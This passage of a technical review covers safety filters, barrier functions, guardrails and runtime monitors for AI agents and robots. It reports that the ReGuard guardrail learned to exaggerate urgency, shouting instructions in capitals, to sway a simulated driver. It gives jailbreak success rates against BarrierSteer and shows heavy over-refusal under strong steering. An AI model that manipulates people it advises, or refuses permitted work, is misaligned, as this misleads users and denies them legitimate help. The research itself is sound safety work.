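Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, define failure by what happens in the world, not by what the agent says. Like some robot safety filters, their guardrail estimates a reachability value function, which is the largest margin from failure that the system can still keep. But it makes this estimate from a language model's internal encoding of the text the model has received, such as the contents of a web page.

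In one of their tests, an agent may remove up to five items from a shopping cart before checkout, and the total must end up below $50. If the cart holds five items at $14 and five at $8, removing the five expensive items leaves $40, a margin of $10. If the agent removes one cheap item first, the lowest total it can still reach is $46. After it removes a second cheap item, the lowest is $52, so it can no longer meet the limit even with three removals left. A guardrail that checks only one step ahead would allow both removals.

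Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model by reinforcement learning in simulators that report the true margin after each action. The resulting guardrail, ReGuard, jointly learns an estimate of the value and a recovery policy. It allows an action if the estimate is positive and otherwise substitutes its own action. It does not need access to the weights of the agent it guards.

In simulated driving, the model read a text description of the car's surroundings and chose whether to steer left, right or straight on. ReGuard's recovery policy reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with direct access to the simulator's state failed in 13.2%, and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, failed in 59.4%. Pandya and colleagues also tested a guardrail that stops the agent when it detects danger. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because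 stopping ended the simulation, and a real car at speed doesn't have that option. Adding a recovery policy to this guardrail barely helped, because the guardrail had learned to recognise only actions that cause an immediate crash and so detected danger too late.

These results support learning detection and recovery together, but a failure rate of 18.8% is far from invariance. ReGuard allowed 44% of the actions that its recovery policy then failed to recover from, because it overestimated its ability to recover. Its value function also treats each internal encoding as a single state of the world, although two different situations can produce the same text.

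The shopping results were weaker evidence. ReGuard kept the total within budget for seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the model it was built from. GPT-4o also kept seven within budget, without any training.

In another test, closer to the problem of meaning, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by a second language model, and intervened only when it judged the driver's intended action dangerous. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to advice that sounded urgent, they fell from 67.8% to 57.1%, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put its instruction in capitals. Its training measured the distance to obstacles and the edge of the road, so it didn't penalize exaggeration. A rule against deceiving the driver would need a simulator that measures how close each sentence comes to deception, which the method can't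 supply.

### Barriers inside a language model

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between safe and unsafe text using a language model's hidden states. As the model writes, it produces a hidden state for each token (a word or part of a word). This hidden state is a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far. The paper's method, BarrierSteer, learns a function b of the hidden state that should be positive when the text is safe and negative when it isn't.

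The training data are responses labelled safe or unsafe. Each label applies to a whole response, so every token in an unsafe response, even a harmless opening word, counts as an unsafe example. Several networks can each learn a barrier for a different kind of harm, and a smooth approximation of the minimum combines these barriers into one.

If b is negative at some token, the method replaces the hidden state with the nearest one that satisfies the control barrier condition. A setting α controls the strength of the correction. When b = −1, the move from the previous hidden state must raise b by about 0.01 if α = 0.01, and by about 1 if α = 1. Computing the correction directly from a formula takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 140 to 191 for the closest earlier method.

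Tran and colleagues tested four models on 80 harmful requests that were not in the training data. They disguised the requests with nine known attack methods, which they had also used in training. They also ran an adaptive attack, not used in training, that adjusted to the defended model. Each cell in the table gives the result without and then with BarrierSteer, at α = 0.01.

| Model | Known attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
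|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The barriers defend very well against known attacks, and they also combine well. On a separate set of requests covering 14 kinds of harm, Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful answers 22.8% of the time. A barrier trained on a single kind of harm reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 barriers together reduced it to 0.9%. But the adaptive attack still succeeded against Gemma about half the time, with large differences between runs, and Qwen lost almost half of its maths ability. Steering Qwen more strongly, by raising α to 1, cut the success rate of adaptive attacks to 2.7%, but the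 model then refused 77% of harmless requests and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

Tran and colleagues prove that each correction satisfies the barrier condition, so under their assumptions a hidden state inside the learned set stays there and one outside moves back towards it. An attack can succeed even when the theorem holds, because the learned barrier b may be positive for a hidden state that leads to harmful text. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the learned barrier and covers hidden states, not text.

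Even a perfect barrier would leave gaps in the guarantee. With α = 0.01, the theorem allows 37% of a violation to remain after 100 tokens, and the model keeps writing in the meantime. The proof also assumes the filter can move the hidden state directly, as it could set a robot's speed, but the next hidden state depends on which token the model picks and how the network processes it. Tran and colleagues assume their approximation holds for one step and repeat the check at every token, which is reasonable engineering but not a proof about a whole answer.

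### Limits chosen by a language model

A system can use a language model to turn a person's words into a formal limit, rather than learning a boundary, and an ordinary safety filter then enforces that limit. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried this with a simulated car on an icy road in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*. The language model takes an instruction such as "drive aggressively and push the limits" and chooses settings from a fixed menu, including how far the car may stray from the centre of its lane (3, 5 or 10 metres) and an initial guess at the road's grip. A controller then keeps the expected probability that the car stays within that distance over a set period above a chosen level, such as 90%.

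With five different language models, the car stayed within 3 metres of the centre 96–100% of the time, whether the user asked for aggressive or cautious driving. Two other controllers kept it there 39–72% of the time. When users wrongly described the icy road as dry, the car still stayed within 3 metres 94–100% of the time, because measurements soon corrected the estimate of grip.

The language model only chooses from the menu, so it can't write a dangerous equation, but it can choose the loosest entry. If a user asks for wider deviations and the model picks 10 metres, the certificate guarantees a limit well outside most lanes. The real top-level constraint is therefore the loosest entry on the menu, which the designer wrote, and anything stricter is a preference the user can revise.

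Wang and colleagues also let language models write the barrier function, as a formula in the distance e from the centre and the limit e_max. The prompt required the function to be at least zero at the centre and at most zero at the limit on either side. These conditions are too weak. One of the functions in the paper, exp(−|e|/e_max) − 1, meets them but is negative everywhere except the exact centre, so it would forbid almost every position. This may be a misprint, since Wang and colleagues report identical behaviour for all the functions they tried. A function could also meet the conditions but allow dangerous positions. For example, (1 − (e/e_max)²)² equals 1 at the centre and 0 at both limits, but it's positive everywhere beyond them, so it would count a car far off the road as safe. Checking the sign at every distance would catch both errors.

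### Who checks the translation?

That check is possible because it is clear what the formula for a lane should mean, but household rules are harder to translate into formulas. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to translate safety rules for household robots into temporal logic, which can state what must always or eventually hold. To grade each translation, they converted it and a reference formula into automata and tested whether the two accept exactly the same sequences of events.

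A small difference in a formula can change what it requires. "Whenever the stove is on, it must eventually be turned off" applies to every use of the stove. If a model writes only "the stove is eventually off", the formula is well-formed, but a robot can satisfy it by turning the stove off once, then turning it back on and leaving it on all night.

A revised version of the paper covers newer models. The first two columns of results come from one simulator, and the last comes from a second simulator with more detailed physics.

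| Model | Formulas equivalent to the reference | Plans both safe and successful | Executions both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.7% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 76.3% | 15.2% |

Even the best translator here got about one formula in six wrong. If a task has ten rules and the errors are independent, it has a 19% chance of translating all ten correctly. Nearly all the wrong formulas from these models were grammatical, so a syntax check would not catch them. The two best translators also did worst in execution, often because a plan that is safe on paper leaves out physical details such as how close a phone ends up to water.

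Zhan and colleagues could use automata to check translations only because they had already prepared the correct formulas. An agent given a new instruction has no reference formula, so a person has to approve the translation, as the principal approves a task contract. Another language model is a poor substitute for formal checking, even for judging behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged recorded executions, it labelled 95% of the safe ones correctly but missed or misdiagnosed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones.

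Formal checking gave the robots more useful feedback than the language-model judge did. Like CaMeLoT, the checker returns the steps that lead to a violation, such as running a microwave with a metal object inside. After up to three rounds of revision, its feedback raised the share of safe executions by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the judge's. Both improved task success by similar amounts. Zhan and colleagues don't present this as a guarantee, because they check only the executions they sampled.

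### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this kind of checking to powerful AI in general. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three components: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The warehouse robot's proof has the same structure, with the robot's equations of motion as the world model and x ≤ 10 as the specification.

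They rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give if it worked. The price rule for the heater shop would be at level 3, as a hand-written rule for a limited property. At level 4, a logical rule can use a neural network to represent a human concept, so a learned detector of deception would fit there. A level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every situation.

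Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that such proofs will give strong protection against major AI threats in the near future. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules from which to deduce what will happen. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance Mars lander, where verifying the software provided a guarantee about the code but not about the landing. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that when a proof is relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers analysed specific threats directly.

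Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be sound without being exact, as long as it includes everything that could happen, even if it also includes much that couldn't. For instance, to show that a virus can't infect people, one could check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, without simulating a whole body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann adds that a monitor can compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a cautious fallback when they differ.

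Even a real guarantee holds only in its model, so monitoring is needed to test whether the model still fits. A critic commenting on Ammann's post wrongly said that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, and also called the hope of useful sound models "risible". Whether a sound model can be useful depends on the subject. For a robot's brakes, a cautious range of values still leaves plenty of safe actions.

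Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models will contain errors and suggest including them in the guarantee. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan of 1,000 steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least 37%. This is a weak guarantee, so long tasks need much better models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to recent methods for learning world models with a measurable error that a verifier could take into account, but it sets out a research programme rather than a finished system. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or evaluation can still lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates.

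The two sides are closer on constraints about meaning. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the ways people might behave and requiring the proof to hold for each one. A reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone could do this for human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The heater shop shows why this is hard. A model that allows customers to draw any conclusion from any sentence is certainly sound, but then every sentence might deceive someone, and the agent's only safe action is to say nothing. Narrowing the set of conclusions requires the missing theory of belief. Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and recommends it for systems such as power grids and supply chains.

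A shop could still restrict its agent to a list of statements that a person has approved. A checker can enforce that list exactly, whatever the agent is trying to sell. But the person approving the statements has to judge whether they mislead, alone or in combination, and the agent can't answer questions nobody anticipated.

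## Does a constrained agent still finish its tasks?

A proof that an agent keeps its constraints doesn't show that it will get any work done, because an agent can satisfy many safety properties by doing nothing. For example, a sales agent can avoid deceiving customers by saying nothing, and a warehouse robot can avoid hitting walls by staying still.

### Stuck against an obstacle

A barrier filter changes each proposed action as little as possible, which can leave a robot permanently stuck. Suppose a robot always heads straight for its target and a round pillar stands in the way. At the pillar, the filter removes the part of the robot's velocity that points into the pillar and leaves the part that runs along its surface. The remaining velocity carries the robot around the pillar if it arrives even slightly off-centre, but if it arrives exactly on the line from the target through the pillar's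 centre, it has no velocity left and stays there.

In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that such stopping points occur only on the boundary of the safe set, and that choosing a different barrier function doesn't remove them. For systems with two state variables and a bounded obstacle, they show under some technical conditions that the number of stopping points is odd, so there is always at least one. The pillar's stopping point is unstable, so a small nudge frees the robot. Other stopping points are stable and draw in any robot that comes near, which can happen inside a U-shaped obstacle.

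Training the proposer with the filter in place can help. In a simulation in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), the robot at first got trapped at a stable stopping point by a round obstacle from a range of starting positions. After training, it reached the goal in every simulated run. But *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) notes that no smooth steering rule can bring a robot to its target from every start in a bounded area with obstacles. Its remedy is to add random noise to the robot's motion. According to *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025), the usual solution is a navigation layer that keeps the robot away from places where it would get stuck. An agent that revises its own subgoals can do this itself by choosing a waypoint beside the obstacle, provided it detects that it has stopped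 making progress.

### Putting the task off for ever

An agent can also fail to finish while moving freely. A filter that rejects any action that would make the task impossible isn't enough to prevent this. Sharpless and colleagues (2026) show why in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, using a system with two states, 0 and 1. Each action picks the next state, and the task is to reach state 1 eventually.

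Suppose the system starts in state 0 and the agent proposes to stay there. The filter permits this because the agent can still complete the task by moving to state 1 at the next step. The same is true at every later step, so the agent can stay in state 0 forever and never complete the task. Choosing the action with the best achievable outcome doesn't prevent this, because staying and moving score the same.

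An agent can keep a task possible at every step and still never finish it. A delivery robot that keeps adopting new subgoals, such as tidying a shelf or checking its battery, may always be able to make the delivery but never make it. Safety properties don't have this problem, because if an agent can still keep a limit at every step, it has never broken that limit.

The filter from So and colleagues guarantees the requirement whatever the proposer does, on the extra condition that a requirement which stays achievable at every step also ends up achieved. They show that this condition holds if every "eventually" or "until" in the requirement has a time limit. The filter then includes a countdown in the state. If the system must reach state 1 within three steps, the agent can stay in state 0 twice. With one step left, staying would make the task impossible, so the filter forces the move to state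 1. The deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, because missing it is a violation at an identifiable moment.

In one demonstration, two simulated robots had to stay exactly two squares apart, collect equipment, reach a worksite within 60 steps and keep returning to a saw and a pile of wood. One robot's own controller directed it to fetch coffee instead. The robots deadlocked when the filter enforced only safety, but completed the task when it enforced the whole requirement. However, the repeated visits had no deadline, so the time-limit result doesn't guarantee that the filter would succeed with every proposer.

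The shield of Anand and colleagues avoids the problem without using deadlines. Each time the robot passes up a postponed action, the shield makes that action more likely. They also prove that, if the robot can meet its objective from every state, a gentle enough shield barely reduces the policy's discounted reward. But a gentle shield may let the robot postpone the action for a long time, and discounting gives little weight to losses that far in the future.

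### Leaving a safe region and coming back

Sometimes the constraint is stricter than the task needs. A drone that works out its position from beacons only needs to see one often enough to stop its position estimate from drifting too far. A filter that kept a beacon in view at every moment could stop the drone from ever crossing a gap between beacons. *Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead requires that the drone never goes longer than a set time without seeing a beacon.

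The filter keeps the drone in states from which a backup controller can bring a beacon into view within a known return time. A clock measures how long the drone has had no beacon in view, and the backup takes over when the time left before the allowed limit equals the return time. In a simulation with a 6-second limit and a 2.2-second return time, the proposer could fly without a beacon in view for up to 3.8 seconds. The backup took over twice, and the drone passed through both of its racing gates. The proof doesn't guarantee that the drone will pass through the gates, because a proposer that kept it hovering in front of one beacon forever would also satisfy the beacon constraint.

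### Blocking safe actions

A filter may also delay a task by rejecting safe actions. Some of these rejections are unavoidable when the sensors can't tell a clear aisle from a blocked one, but others come from the filter's search for a safe plan.

Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, limit this second kind of caution. Their filter predicts the state after the proposed action and draws N random sequences of subsequent actions. If at least one sequence is safe, the filter accepts the proposed action and stores the safest sequence as a backup. Otherwise, it follows its existing backup. As in a predictive safety filter, a safe sequence must end in a terminal safe set.

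When the filter rejects a proposal, the theorem states with confidence 1 − β that at most a fraction ε of the sequences it might have drawn were safe, provided that

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1).

With ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the filter needs 757 samples.

The theorem doesn't limit how often the filter rejects safe actions. Suppose a proposed action leaves the robot an escape route that only one random sequence in 2,000 would follow. The chance that all 757 samples miss it is 0.9995⁷⁵⁷, or about 68%, so the filter would usually reject this safe action and still satisfy the theorem. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the bound depends on how the filter draws its samples.

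The sampling method made a large difference in the tests. On a test grid, the filter rejected the proposal at 4,672 positions when the sampler spread its guesses over several routes, and at 5,730 when it concentrated on one. Taking ten times as many samples with the multi-route sampler reduced its rejections only to 4,549. In one run, the robot reached its goal with the multi-route sampler but got stuck with the single-route one. At a simulated road junction with five vehicles, 15 of 100 test cases ended in a collision without the filter and none did with it. But the filter intervened in 38 cases, 23 of which would have ended safely anyway.

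### Repairing a specification

A shield may also block progress because its surroundings have broken one of its assumptions. The shield's specification lists these assumptions and the guarantees that the agent must keep as long as the assumptions hold. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects broken assumptions and rewrites the specification during operation.

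One example is a pump in a mine. It must run after the water gets high and must be off after a sensor detects methane, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both guarantees.

The repair first loosens the assumptions just enough to allow what has happened. It then tests whether the agent can still keep every guarantee, and weakens guarantees only if the agent can't. In the mine example, the system drops the assumption and changes the first guarantee to "run the pump after high water unless there is methane". It leaves the methane rule unchanged. Weakening that rule would also have resolved the conflict, so the choice depends on a judgement about which outcome is worse.

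In a second test, an agent controlled a submarine in the Atari game *Seaquest*. The shield assumed that oxygen fell by one unit per step, but partway through, it began to fall by two. The repair kept the guarantee that the submarine never runs out of oxygen and removed two goals for rescuing divers, which were no longer achievable. In the evaluation, the submarine always ran out of oxygen with the original shield and never with the repaired one. With the repaired shield, the average score was 59, down from 225 in training, when oxygen fell more slowly. An agent trained with constrained policy optimization also never ran out of oxygen, but it had learned to be so cautious that it scored only 20.

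After a repair, the agent can make progress again, but the shield doesn't force it to, so it could still put off the remaining rescues forever. Progress may also depend on an assumption that nobody can check. For example, high water in the mine is guaranteed to clear eventually only if the methane repeatedly disappears for at least two steps at a time. However long the methane has lasted, it might still disappear for two steps later, so the system can only issue a warning.

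A designer who regards a guarantee as a top-level constraint has to prevent the repair from changing it. Georgescu and colleagues' procedure tries small changes first, but if they all fail, it can end with a guarantee that requires nothing.

### Checking the whole mission

A command can be safe for a vehicle and still prevent it from finishing its mission, for example by taking it past a checkpoint it can't return to. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tests a monitor for such commands. Before the vehicle carries out a command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the vehicle would become unsafe, enter a restricted area or no longer be able to reach its checkpoints and goal within its remaining budget. If waiting counts against the budget, the vehicle also can't postpone a checkpoint indefinitely.

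Each method was tested in 108 simulated missions with faults injected into the planner's commands. The vehicle completed 44% with no monitor, 44% with a Simplex checker that considered only driving safety, and 73% with the mission monitor. The Simplex checker detected none of the mission faults because they broke none of the rules it checked. With a learned planner, the mission monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75% over 36 missions.

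Looking further ahead helped up to a point.

| Steps predicted | Missions completed | Fallbacks per mission | Feasible commands wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 | 1% |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 | 2% |
| 4 | 72% | 5.2 | 8% |
| 6 | 73% | 5.5 | 11% |
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 | 2% |

The last column comes from separate runs without faults. Their success rates are all multiples of one sixth, so there may have been very few runs, which would explain why the error rate rises and then falls.

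Vehicles with the monitor still entered restricted areas in 15% of missions, down from 31%, so the monitor does not prove invariance. The fallback had taken over in all 30 missions that failed, and 24 of them included a failure of driving safety. The fallback slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane, which doesn't help it reach a checkpoint it has missed. Tsai and Hariri therefore conclude that a fallback that can plan a new route would help more than better detection.

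### When stopping does harm

Many safety proofs rely on a resting state, in which the system can stay indefinitely without breaking its constraint. A robot can stand still in front of a wall, and an agent with a budget can stop spending. An aircraft can circle, but only while it has fuel. The mine pump has no resting state when water is high and methane is present, because running the pump risks an explosion and leaving it off risks a flood. The water keeps rising while the repair system pauses the agent to compute a new shield.

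Software tasks can lack a resting state too. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders from an old database to a new one. If it stops halfway, the orders are split between the two, and the shop may lose some or send them twice. A checker that suspends the agent when a rule changes could cause this.

How much an agent can still recover depends on what it has already done. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes:

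- Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing.
- Reversible actions, such as creating a file, have an exact inverse.
- Compensable actions can only be offset, as when an agent cancels a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions, such as a settled payment, can't be offset at an acceptable cost.

If a user changes the task and an earlier compensable action conflicts with the new version, the agent has to do extra work to offset that action. If the conflicting action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. Both results follow from the definitions, so a better planner can't avoid them once the agent has acted.

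Zhai and colleagues propose going back to just before the earliest conflicting action and replanning. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this produced results as good as starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

With real tools, an agent may not know whether an action took effect, such as when a payment request times out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that retrying is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't take effect, or if repeating it has no further effect. It also warns that an action taken to offset the first can fail. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, reports that rollback is the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and that even fewer can undo external effects such as payments.

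Some systems plan how to recover before anything fails. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which generates an offsetting action for each step when it builds the workflow and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. But a language model writes the offsetting actions, so the fallback comes from the same kind of untrusted component as the plan.

For a task like the database move, a checker has to treat everything between two resting states as one decision. Before the first step, it should confirm that the agent can either finish the move or restore the old database under every condition the model allows. The agent's permission to finish or restore then has to remain valid if its subgoal changes halfway. The agent should also leave irreversible steps until last, as Zhai and colleagues recommend, for example by deleting the old database only after someone has checked the new one.

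If the agent can't be sure of either finishing or going back, no filter can make the task safe once it has begun. The agent has to decline the task, or the principal has to accept a stated risk. Where the surroundings can become dangerous on their own, as in the mine, the agent has to act early, by pumping while the water is low and the air is clear.
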